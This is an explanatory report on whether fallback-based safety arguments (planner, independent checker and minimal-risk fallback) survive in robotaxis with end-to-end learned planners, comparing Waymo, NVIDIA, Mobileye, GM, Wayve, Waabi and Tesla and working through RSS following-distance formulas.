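# Do fallback-based safety arguments still hold when robotaxi planning is learned end to end?

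## What is a fallback-based safety argument, and what does end-to-end learning change?

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Before it goes on the road, its developer needs reason to believe that it is safe enough, and usually has to explain that reasoning to a regulator. Engineers set out the reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from one broad claim, that the vehicle is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. It divides this into a claim about driving inside the conditions the designers intended and a claim about what happens outside them, and keeps dividing until engineering evidence can support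 each piece.

One long-standing argument in such cases, called the fallback argument, is that the car can be safe even when the software that decides where it goes is wrong. That software is too complicated for anyone to prove correct, but simpler software checks each decision before the car acts on it and can stop the car. Developers are now moving more of the driving task into large neural networks that learn from recorded driving, and that changes what the simpler software has to work with.

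### The modular driving stack

For more than two decades, most driving software was a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) into a list of objects, each with a bounding box, position and velocity. Prediction uses that list to forecast where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning uses the forecasts to produce a trajectory, a sequence of future positions and speeds for the car. Control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

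The connections between modules are the important parts for a safety argument. The object list is an interpretable interface, an intermediate output that engineers or other software can read and check. An engineer who wants to know why the car failed to brake for a pedestrian can check whether the pedestrian was on the list, and a second program can read the same list while the car is moving.

Any module in a modular system may contain machine learning, but the older planners relied heavily on hand-written rules. Nebot and Berrio Perez see this reliance as a weakness because the number of possible traffic situations has no practical limit, so engineers can spend years adding rules for rare cases without covering them all.

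### Simplex and the planner-plus-checker pattern

The idea of guarding complicated software with simple software predates robotaxis. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, proposed the Simplex architecture for factories and defence systems whose owners were afraid to upgrade their software. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. But copies share the same bugs, and voting makes upgrades awkward. If engineers improve only a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes them, and if they change the majority and the new version has a bug, the whole system fails. Simplex instead pairs different programs that both meet the same safety requirements. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote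 the control software and added any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that the new code could improve the balancing but not degrade it.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first, under a time limit, and may rearrange the items but not add, alter or delete any. A short routine then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final output is correct however bad the fast program is.

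Driving is harder than sorting because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is "correct". Sha instead asks whether the command would leave the system in a state from which the simple controller could still keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and as recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the system within recoverable states from then on. The system must switch to the simple controller while the state is still recoverable, with a margin for reaction time. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should fly only within the envelope that a secondary controller, based on the older control laws of the 747, can handle.

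Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, proposed a similar division for self-driving cars. The learned software drives. A monitor written without machine learning carries all the safety requirements, and intervenes when the car's outputs or state leave a defined safe envelope. Engineers also call this arrangement doer/checker; here the two parts are the planner and the checker. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, give the rule as a formula, which in simpler notation reads:

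$$c = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \in A \\ f & \text{if } p \notin A \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the command the car carries out, $p$ is the planner's proposal, $A$ is the set of commands that pass the check, and $f$ is the fallback command. The software checks a command by predicting the car's state a fixed number of steps ahead, and rejects the command if any predicted state breaks a limit, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles.

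A fallback is the alternative behaviour or system that takes over when the checker rejects a trajectory or a component fails. It is needed because a moving car cannot simply switch itself off. Koopman and Wagner point out that pulling over or stopping in the lane takes only a few seconds, during which little else has time to go wrong, so simpler and cheaper software can do it. The aim is a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that the car brings itself to when it cannot continue its trip. What counts as minimal risk depends on the place and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in a British standards vocabulary, gives the examples of a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway, which might drive to the hard shoulder and stop gently, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged front lidar, which might halt at once.

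Standards tend to use "fallback" more narrowly than this report. The definition in Standardland's *fallback* covers only a response to a system failure or to leaving the intended operating conditions. Here, the term also covers the milder case in which the car brakes because one trajectory was rejected and then continues its trip.

### The four premises

The fallback argument accepts that the planner will sometimes propose a dangerous trajectory. It concludes that the car is acceptably safe anyway, provided that four things hold on those occasions:

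1. Perception: the checker perceives the hazard.
2. Judgement: the checker correctly judges the proposed trajectory.
3. Independence: the checker does not fail together with the planner.
4. Alternative: a safer alternative exists, and the car carries it out.

Imagine a robotaxi travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) down a residential street. 25 metres ahead, a child on a scooter is coming out from behind a delivery van stopped at the kerb. The planner proposes to continue at the same speed.

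The perception premise holds only if the checker's description of the scene includes the child, with roughly the right position and speed. If that description includes only the van, the road looks clear and the checker approves the trajectory.

The checker must then judge the trajectory. It projects the child's path forward and calculates that the child and the car would reach the same spot in about two and a half seconds, so it should reject the trajectory. It should also let the car drive past an adult who is just standing on the pavement, because braking for everyone on the pavement would make the car useless and increase the risk of rear-end collisions.

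Now suppose the planner proposed to drive on because the perception software had merged the child and the van into one object. A checker that reads the same object list would also miss the child, so the independence premise fails. The premise would also fail if both programs ran on one computer and it crashed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly redundant components fail together.

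Whether an alternative exists depends partly on the car's stopping distance. A car at speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and braking deceleration $a$, needs $vt + v^2/2a$ to stop. At 10 metres per second, with half a second to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 5 plus 10, or 15 metres. The child is 25 metres away, so the car can stop. If the checker had rejected the trajectory only when the child was 12 metres away, the state would no longer have been recoverable by braking, even though the rejection was correct. The brakes also have to receive the command, and stopping has to be safer than going on, which it may not be if a lorry is close behind.

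How often dangers get through depends heavily on whether the checker and fallback fail independently of the planner. In an invented example, the planner proposes something dangerous once in 10,000 miles, and the checker and fallback together miss one danger in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated to the planner's errors, a danger gets through once in 10 million miles. If half of the planner's errors come from a perception fault that the checker shares, a danger gets through about once in 20,000 miles. Engineers who tested the checker on its own would find it equally good in both cases.

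The early Simplex work took some of these premises for granted. Sha and colleagues assumed that the state of the controlled machine was observable, which is reasonable for a pendulum with a sensor on it, but on a city street, observing the state is much of the problem. Koopman's keynote *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) says that a fixed safety envelope might make planning safe, but that validating learned perception will be more problematic. Independence was also limited from the start. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes the simple controller or the switching logic leaves the machine unprotected.

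A checker can also apply only the criteria that its engineers gave it. Tsai and Hariri planted faults in a simulated driving planner, such as routes through restricted zones. Over 108 runs, a Simplex-style checker that assessed local driving safety detected none of the faults. The experiment's design made that result almost inevitable, but a robotaxi that drives carefully into a closed road would pass the same kind of check.

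Standards fill only part of the gap. ISO (2024) sets minimum requirements for the manoeuvre that brings a car to a minimal risk condition. It doesn't cover how to detect a failure or how to decide to start the manoeuvre, on the grounds that the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the cases that trigger it.

### What "end-to-end" can mean

"End-to-end" describes how developers train the software, though people often use it as if it described the software's internal structure. In a conventional modular stack, engineers can separately train perception on labelled objects and prediction on recorded paths. In end-to-end training, the error signal flows from the driving output back through every learned component to the sensor input, so they all adjust together to the task of driving.

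Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that joint training lets a system find the internal representations that best suit driving as a whole, rather than those that suit a subtask such as drawing boxes around cars. A network trained on data from a very large fleet may also respond sensibly to situations nobody wrote a rule for. Developers commonly train the network first to imitate good human drivers, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, to improve it on rare and dangerous events, many of them simulated. If this works as well as its supporters expect, the learned planner will need its fallback less often than a hand-written planner did.

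End-to-end training can produce a monolithic model, a single network that maps sensor data to a trajectory and need not produce readable output in between. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, roughly this way, as one network that replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code.

A structured end-to-end model keeps separate components and still outputs readable items such as objects and lanes, but the same error signal trains all of it. Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* describes a version that Bosch, the car-parts supplier, presented at a conference in Vienna, with distinct blocks for perception, fusion and planning. Koopman, whom Yoshida interviewed, describes another variety, a single large network with one output for objects and another for the plan. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told Yoshida that "pure" end-to-end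 models are not enough to guarantee safety at scale, which does not rule out less pure forms of end-to-end training.

A monolithic model challenges the perception premise most directly, because it gives the checker no object list to read. The checker therefore needs its own view of the road. A simple obstacle sensor may not distinguish a pedestrian from a drifting sheet of newspaper. Software that can do so reliably approaches the planner's complexity, but the checker was originally attractive because it was simple.

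A checker can still test an end-to-end planner's trajectory, because the trajectory is a set of positions and speeds that can be checked without knowing how the planner arrived at them. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a Simplex system can be safe with no internal information about either controller, and applies the method to neural networks that keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding. An unreadable planner therefore does not by itself invalidate the fallback argument. But the checker does lose the planner's forecast of other road users. If the car pulls out in front of a van because the network has learned that such vans slow down, the checker has to make its own forecast or assume the worst and brake.

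Structured models still produce an object list for a checker to read, but the checker may not be independent of the planner. The list and the trajectory may depend on the same learned features, so one error can corrupt both. The existence of a list also doesn't show that the planner relied on it, because other information can pass between the components. Mathias Pillin, Bosch Mobility's chief technology officer, presented it as an advantage that the interfaces between modules adapt during training. This probably does improve driving performance, but it also means that the reliability of what the checker reads can change whenever the developer retrains the system. When an audience member asked Pillin how interpretable those interfaces were, Yoshida heard no clear answer.

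A modular stack never guaranteed that the checker was independent of the planner either, since the checker could read the planner's own object list. End-to-end training makes such sharing deeper and harder to trace. A monolithic model might even help, because a developer who has to build separate perception for the checker at least removes one shared source of error.

The alternative premise depends mostly on where the fallback comes from. Kodiak AI, a developer of self-driving trucks, describes a planner that prepares both the normal trajectory and the fallback trajectory, and a separate safety computer that carries them out. The separate computer protects against some hardware failures. But if a developer replaces the planner with a learned model, the fallback trajectory becomes a learned output too. A simpler, hand-written fallback avoids that problem but brings back the Boeing 777's constraint,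 because the learned planner then has to stay within situations that the fallback can handle. A planner that merges into tight gaps as a confident human would may not always stay within them.

### Letting crash rates carry the claim

A developer can also argue for safety by counting crashes, without using any of the four premises. If a fleet has driven far enough, on roads and in conditions like those it will meet in future, and has crashed less often per mile than human drivers would have, then it is safe enough. The same argument applies to modular, structured and monolithic systems. The crash count includes failures that nobody thought to write a check for, and the developer can take full credit for the dangerous trajectories that a learned planner never proposes.

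Evidence from miles driven is also unavailable at the start, when the fleet has no miles to count. For the most serious crashes, Koopman and Wagner's estimates of the testing needed run to hundreds of millions of miles. Those miles are evidence only about the software that drove them. Koopman told Yoshida that a Waymo car rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim that the old safety data carries over is suspect.

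## What checks remain around the learned planners of today's developers?

By September 2026 Waymo was running driverless taxis in 14 US cities, according to Business Standard's *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service with safety driver*. The company has described two different learned driving systems. One is a research model that goes from camera images to a trajectory without requiring any intermediate step, and the other drives its taxis. Comparing them gives a good idea of what Waymo thought it had to add for a system that carries passengers.

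### EMMA, a research prototype

Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, tested how well a general-purpose AI model could drive with very little added to it. The researchers, all at Waymo, took a small version of Gemini, Google's family of models for text and images, and trained it further on recorded driving. The model receives video from the cameras around the car, a route instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written out as text. It answers with the car's next positions, also as text:

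$$O_{\text{trajectory}} = G(T_{\text{intent}}, T_{\text{ego}}, V)$$

Here $G$ is the model, $T_{\text{intent}}$ the route instruction, $T_{\text{ego}}$ the car's past positions and $V$ the video. Training requires only recordings of where a car went next, so nobody has to label pedestrians or lanes. The car needs neither lidar nor a detailed map.

EMMA's score was the distance between its predicted path and the path the recorded car took. On nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes, the best version was off by 0.29 metres on average over three seconds, compared with 0.35 metres for the best earlier method that also used no labels. On a Waymo benchmark, its error at five seconds was 0.54 metres, compared with 0.63 for the best older model. One of the older models, MotionLM, used a manually produced map and object positions derived largely from lidar, so this was a good result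 for cameras alone. But the best version had trained on about 203,000 hours of Waymo's own recordings, and without them EMMA did worse at five seconds than the best older model.

These scores measure how closely a planner matches a recorded driver. The test replays a recording, so a bad path has no consequences. Hwang and colleagues also concede that continuing the car's past motion solves many nuScenes scenes.

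EMMA can also produce readable outputs. Given a different prompt, it lists the objects around the car with their positions and sizes, traces the lanes, or answers whether something is blocking the road. It can write a rationale along with its path: a description of the scene, the important objects and what they are doing, and one of 12 standard decisions, such as "keep speed, then brake". Writing the rationale improved planning by 6.7 percent. Most of the gain came from naming the important objects and the decision, and describing the scene alone did not help.

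The researchers don't claim that EMMA's readable outputs give the checker back its object list. They point out that EMMA can plan a path without producing any of these outputs, and that the outputs usually agree with each other but aren't guaranteed to. Writing the path before the rationale made no significant difference to how well EMMA planned, and the researchers suggest that a car short of time could write only the path. But a rationale written after the path cannot have guided the choice of path, and if the car skips the rationale, the checker can't use it.

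The paper reports a failure that shows how this could matter. While planning to edge left, EMMA missed a distant oncoming vehicle in one video frame and detected it in the next. A checker reading the object list during the first frame would have had no basis for rejecting the plan.

EMMA faced several obstacles to use in a real car. It could not use lidar or radar, which limited how accurately it could estimate distance, and it processed at most four frames at a time, so it had almost no memory. Testing it took a lot of computation because a simulator had to generate realistic camera images, whereas a simulator for an older planner only has to move objects around. It was also too slow. Even a faster variant, which the researchers sped up partly by removing the explicit reasoning, produced only three outputs a second, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers more than three metres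 in that interval. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that a monolithic design like EMMA makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

### The system in Waymo's taxis

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes the Waymo Foundation Model. In this report's terms, this is a structured end-to-end model with three main components.

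The sensor fusion encoder is the fast part of the system. It combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces a list of objects, along with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training rather than from an engineer's definition. Dolgov illustrates why speed matters with an object that appears from behind a parked car, a case similar to that of the child on the scooter.

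Waymo uses a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, for the slower work. Waymo used Gemini to train it to recognise situations that are rare in driving data. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be physically clear, and a system that only looks for free space might drive through. The vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

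The world decoder receives the output of both. It forecasts what other road users will do, draws a detailed map, generates trajectories for the car, and produces what Waymo calls "signals for trajectory validation".

So perception still passes an object list to planning, but it now passes embeddings as well. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo's embeddings resemble those in an earlier Waymo research paper, where the numbers describing a pedestrian might capture the position of the head, arms and legs. If so, the planner may infer from the child's posture that she is about to push off, while the readable list holds only her position and speed. A checker that relies on the list has less information than the planner it checks.

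Waymo kept the readable outputs because they let software validate the car's decisions while it drives, make simulation more efficient, and give clear feedback during training. They also let engineers test perception by itself, by checking whether the encoder found everything they know was in a scene.

The full model is too large for a car, so Waymo first trains a large "teacher" version and then uses distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour. The students run in the taxis and are divided into the same components. Waymo reports that the students keep the teachers' superior performance but gives no figures, and an onboard checker has to catch the student's mistakes rather than the teacher's.

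Before a new version reaches the road, Waymo tests it with two other systems. The Simulator generates traffic that reacts to the car, and the Critic looks through real and simulated driving for bad behaviour. These tests are useful, but the fallback argument needs something that can stop a particular trajectory while the car is driving. Both systems are also built from the same foundation model as the driving software. Waymo says that without the Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains, because the driving software and the Critic could both miss a kind of hazard that the foundation model represents badly.

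### A validation layer that is "AI-based" and a "hard backstop"

In December, Waymo wrote that its cars have a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories the learned model generates. This layer matters most for the fallback argument, but Waymo described it in one sentence and did not explain how it verifies the trajectories.

In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, described the layer as independent and "AI-based" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. He writes that it checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

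Those two descriptions seem to conflict. Since Simplex, checkers have been appealing because engineers could inspect them, and they cannot inspect a neural network in the same way. But a limit can be fixed even when learned software decides whether a trajectory breaks it. Anyone can read a rule that the car must never pass within a metre of a pedestrian. To apply it to the child on the scooter, the software has to predict where she will be in two and a half seconds, and a neural network may well do that better than a formula. A speed limit takes less judgement, because once the software knows the limit it only has to compare two numbers.

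Waymo's description would fit either a layer with hand-written limits, partly learned assessment and a final veto, or a network that learned from examples to recognise violations and outputs a verdict. With hand-written limits, an engineer can at least read what counts as a violation. Waymo hasn't said which design is closer to its own.

There is a reasonable case for either kind of learned checker. A fixed rule that always assumes the worst would stop the car for many people who are just standing on the pavement, and engineers who loosen the rule to prevent this may loosen it too far. Reinforcement learning can train a checker on thousands of simulated near misses that a fleet would rarely meet. However, engineers can prove that a short program always rejects a trajectory that exceeds a numerical limit, whereas they can only measure how often a learned checker is right, which is the same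 sort of evidence they have for the planner.

Waymo also does not say in what respect the layer is independent. It could have its own software but use the planner's view of the road. The December post suggests at least some sharing, since it lists validation during driving as a benefit of the model's readable outputs, and the world decoder produces validation signals. Buteau's *lessons from dmitri dolgov* summarises an interview in which Dolgov similarly said that structured representations, such as objects and roads, give Waymo extra layers of real-time validation. The layer could also have another source, such as a basic lidar check for anything solid in the car's path. If it does not, and the encoder merges the child with the van, the layer will not detect her either.

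Waymo also has not disclosed what happens after the layer rejects a trajectory. The planner might offer its next-best trajectory, or a stored emergency stop or a separate simple planner might take over. These options differ a good deal in safety, because a second proposal from a planner that has just misread the scene is a weaker safeguard than a stop prepared beforehand. Nor has Waymo published how often the layer overrules the planner, which would help outsiders judge how much the taxis' safety depends on the layer.

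Waymo has been more open about its hardware. *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes an onboard computer with two independent parts that normally share the work. If one develops a fault, the other takes over, so a single hardware fault doesn't disable both the planner and the validation layer. This doesn't protect against software mistakes if both parts run the same software, and Waymo doesn't say how it divides the planner and the validation layer between them.

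### An older stack beside the learned one: NVIDIA

The chip maker NVIDIA supplies computers and software to companies that build self-driving cars. In a brochure for its Halos safety system, NVIDIA (2025) shows two complete driving systems side by side, an end-to-end model and a traditional modular stack. The diagram also has boxes for safety guardrails and for "anomalies and uncertainty", and the car's controls receive either a "validated E2E plan" or a "fallback plan". The modular stack most likely supplies the fallback plan, though labels on a diagram are weak evidence of how a car behaves.

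On that reading, this design is the closest to Simplex, because the learned planner drives and an older, more predictable system serves as its backup. It also keeps the interpretable interface, since the modular stack still produces its own object list. If the end-to-end model fails to detect the child, the modular stack may still detect her, although both depend on the same sensors.

A modular stack that could take over safely anywhere would be nearly good enough to drive the taxi by itself, but developers are turning to end-to-end models because they think modular stacks are not good enough for that. If the modular stack is the weaker driver, it will tend to receive control in the situations that were too hard for the end-to-end model. That may be acceptable if it only has to stop the car, but the brochure does not specify whether the fallback plan is to stop or to continue the trip.

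In a later post about robotaxis, NVIDIA describes its guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions". They differ from Waymo's AI-based layer, but less than that description implies. Deterministic software gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to test, but it can be consistently wrong. The guardrails also include what NVIDIA calls "world model perception", but NVIDIA does not explain how it works. If a neural network does the perceiving, even readable rules are applied to that network's description of the scene.

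Other safeguards come from ordinary cars. Automatic emergency braking can stop a robotaxi just as it can stop any other vehicle. Lane departure and collision warnings alert a driver, so in a driverless car they help only if other software responds to them. NVIDIA also isolates safety-critical functions from other software on the same machine, aiming to keep failures in that software from affecting the vehicle's controls.

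NVIDIA operates no robotaxis in either account. The post says its partners are launching or preparing programmes, including one by Uber and Autobrains in Munich and others in Taiwan, Southeast Asia and Saudi Arabia. Partners can choose their own driving models, so a given robotaxi may not use the two-stack design described in the brochure.

### Two designs called "Compound AI": Mobileye and GM

Mobileye, which sells driving chips and software to carmakers, stays closer to the modular tradition. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate components for sensing, planning and acting, each with its own model or models, which engineers develop independently. The system combines cameras, radar and lidar with a map that Mobileye builds from data many cars send in, and the company says these independent paths reinforce one another.

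Mobileye deliberately writes some driving rules as formulas instead of having the system learn them. These formulas, called the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model, cover matters such as the distance to keep from the car in front. Mobileye argues that core safety principles don't need to be learned, and that writing them down keeps the system stable and interpretable.

Mobileye's design preserves more of the original fallback argument than the other learned designs do. Its sensing stage produces output that the planner can read, so another program could read it too, and RSS supplies a fixed standard. But the 2025 account leaves unclear where RSS sits in the system. RSS might veto finished trajectories, as a checker does, or limit the planner's options while the planner is still choosing. If the planner applies the RSS formulas itself, a fault in the planner could disable them too.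 Mobileye also doesn't say in that account what the car does if no available trajectory satisfies the formulas. Its products range from driver assistance to Mobileye Drive, a system for fully driverless vehicles.

General Motors uses the same name for a more thoroughly learned design. Agarwal (2026), who directs the company's onboard autonomy work, sets out its view of the options in *Compound AI*. He considers modular systems safe and easy to validate but poor at coping with new places, and pure end-to-end systems to have the opposite strengths. He thinks a third option, putting guardrails around an end-to-end model, helps with safety but leaves engineers with a model they can't easily interpret or validate.

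GM also puts structure inside the model. A shared encoder processes the sensor data, and perception decoders turn its output into readable tracks of moving objects and a map. The trajectory generator uses both, along with the encoder's embeddings. Guardrails then act on the trajectory, checking physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal calls the guardrails "analytical", which suggests they use formulas rather than another network.

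The guardrails can also use the perception decoders' output. This is the design's weak spot for the fallback argument, because the same output informs the trajectory generator and shapes the training rewards, which penalise collisions and crossed boundaries. If the decoders regularly miss a type of object, the model could fail to learn to avoid it, the trajectory could run through it, and the guardrails could fail to block that trajectory. GM may well have other sensing that Agarwal's overview does not mention, such as a conventional emergency-braking system.

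GM presents the design as the basis for products ranging from simple driver assistance to privately owned driverless cars. None of these is a robotaxi, and the driverless cars are still only planned.

### Single-network developers: Wayve, Waabi and Tesla

Wayve, a British company, has gone further towards the monolithic model. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, the interviewer describes its system as a gigantic neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs motion. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, says this is right at a very simple level. He says Wayve cannot just train on more data and hope that hallucinations go away, and that the architecture itself has to be "safe by design" while remaining end-to-end and learned from data. He thinks pairing such a network with a rule-based stack often gives the worst of both.

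Kendall doesn't describe what makes the architecture safe by design. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram but could find no explanation of what it does. A Wayve blog post from 2024 mentions an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem, which the company improves with simulated data and can equip with additional kinds of sensor. This may be the same subsystem. The post refers to its "latent representations", meaning the internal numbers of a neural network, so the reflex is probably learned. It could be a checker with a veto, a second planner for emergencies, or extra training inside the main network. Only the first two would provide the kind of fallback that the four premises describe.

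At present, the fallback in Wayve's cars is a person at the wheel. Wayve and Uber opened a taxi service in London on 3 September 2026, and Wayve (2026) calls the rides supervised. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human, and that the British permit route for driverless taxis remains unused. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reports that an operator briefly took control at an intersection near Big Ben during a press demonstration two days before the launch.

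An attentive supervisor provides most of what the fallback argument requires. She sees the road with her own eyes, judges the situation without using the planner's features, and can brake. She may react too late, but she will not share a software fault with the car. Wayve can therefore learn a lot from its supervised rides about how well the network drives, but much less about how well the car would protect itself without a supervisor. Neither company could give a date for driverless service.

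Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, makes the strongest claim about readability. Waabi's *Redefining safety* calls its end-to-end trained system "fully interpretable" and says that it can show exactly why it made a decision. If this is accurate, Waabi has kept something that a checker could use, but the page does not describe a checker. It describes redundant hardware and software, and a minimal-risk manoeuvre if a fault occurs, which cover a broken sensor or a crashed computer. These measures may not cover the case at the centre of the fallback argument, in which the planner proposes something dangerous while every component is working normally, because ordinary fault detection would find no fault.

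Before moving to end-to-end learning, Tesla preferred explicit modules because they were easier to debug. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, told a conference that the company then found that "codifying human values was really difficult", as quoted by Understanding AI. His remarks concern the planner and leave open what checks its trajectories or what would take over from it. The cars rely on cameras alone, so a checker with separate perception would have to start from the same images. Business Standard places Tesla among the companies catching up with Waymo's driverless service but does not specify how much of Tesla's service runs unsupervised.

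### The designs side by side

In the table, "not stated" means that the accounts discussed above give no answer to the question. The company may have answered it in other documents or privately to a regulator.

| Developer and status | Proposes the trajectory | Checks it | Is the checker learned? | Is its perception separate? | Takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: driverless taxis in 14 US cities | Structured end-to-end model | Onboard validation layer | Yes, at least partly | Not stated; some sharing likely | Not stated |
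| NVIDIA: supplier; partners' robotaxis at an early stage | End-to-end model | Guardrails | Rules are hand-written; perception not explained | Apparently, through the modular stack, but with the same sensors | Apparently the modular stack's plan |
| Mobileye: supplier of assisted and driverless systems | Separate planning component | RSS formulas, possibly inside the planner | No | Several kinds of sensor; none stated for the checker alone | Not stated |
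| GM: driver assistance; driverless personal cars planned | Structured end-to-end model | Guardrails on physics, space and margins | Apparently not | Can share the planner's | Not stated |
| Wayve: supervised taxis in London | Single end-to-end network | Human supervisor; role of "safety expert sub-system" unknown | Sub-system probably learned | Human: yes; sub-system: not stated | Human supervisor |
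| Waabi: self-driving trucks | End-to-end trained system | Fault detection; no trajectory check described | Not stated | Not stated | Minimal-risk manoeuvre after a fault |
| Tesla: driverless extent unclear | End-to-end network using cameras | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Only Waymo's row describes a service that is clearly driverless. Of the seven companies, Waymo has reported the most driverless experience, and it has kept a separate trajectory check. That is some evidence that such a check is useful in practice, but not strong evidence, because Waymo began with a modular system and has never shown how its taxis would perform without the check. The table also omits Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai, which run robotaxis in several Chinese cities, and it might look different if it included their designs.

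### What each company stands to gain

Every developer here recommends an architecture that suits its business. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Thirumalai says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale on which it operates. The article observes that the standards Waymo wants the industry and regulators to adopt also favour its biggest advantage, a long head start in testing and driving. A rule requiring lidar, detailed maps and a separate validation layer would cost Waymo little and some of its rivals a great deal. Waymo has tried both approaches, so its opinion deserves weight, but Axios reports no test results to support Thirumalai's claim.

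Wayve, by contrast, has a commercial interest in avoiding hand-written checks. It wants to sell one driving model to many carmakers, and Kendall told Sequoia Capital that building a separate network for each application would overload the company. Hand-written checks would create a similar burden if engineers had to adapt them to every vehicle and country. Tesla has committed to cameras and end-to-end learning, and Understanding AI notes that optimism about its self-driving project has pushed up its share price. Waabi promotes its simulator as an efficient way to test, and because it has fewer road miles than Waymo, it benefits if regulators accept simulated miles.

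For the suppliers, the link is mostly in the hardware. NVIDIA sells the onboard computers, and a car that runs two driving stacks needs more computing power than a car that runs one. NVIDIA also operates an accredited laboratory that inspects how partners integrate its safety products. Mobileye rates its EyeQ6 High chip at 34 trillion operations per second, while Waymo claims more than 1,000 trillion for its custom sensor-processing chips alone. Small specialised models are easier to run on a modest chip than one enormous model, so Mobileye has reason to prefer them. GM wants a single system that it can scale down for its cheaper cars and up for its driverless ones, and Agarwal presents Compound AI as such a system.

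These interests also affect what companies choose to disclose. Understanding AI suggests that the real differences between the systems are probably smaller than either side admits, and that Wayve and Tesla may play down the modular parts of their designs because investors are funding a radical break with Waymo's approach. If so, those cars may contain more checking software than their developers advertise. Waymo, by contrast, benefits from making its validation layer sound as solid as possible. It calls this layer a "hard backstop", but outsiders have not been able to examine it.

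## Can a checker judge a trajectory when the planner's reasoning cannot be read?

A checker can test a trajectory without knowing how the planner chose it, if the checker has a description of the car's surroundings. A structured end-to-end model may supply a wrong description, and a monolithic model may supply none. The perception and judgement premises therefore both depend on where the description comes from.

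### A following-distance check in full

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formulas can check a trajectory without using anything from inside the planner. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases them on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. The formulas are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash and that it allows for reasonable mistakes by others. They do not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, since a car with traffic on all sides cannot escape a neighbouring car that swerves into it.

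One formula gives the minimum gap between a car and the car in front:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the robotaxi, which is the rear car, and $v_f$ is the speed of the front car. The robotaxi takes a response time $\rho$ to start braking, and it may accelerate at up to $a$ during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$. The front car may brake at a rate of up to $b_f$.

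The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the robotaxi keeps accelerating for the whole response time and then brakes only moderately. The first two terms are the distance the robotaxi covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping, which gives the robotaxi more room.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The robotaxi takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car might brake at 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres.

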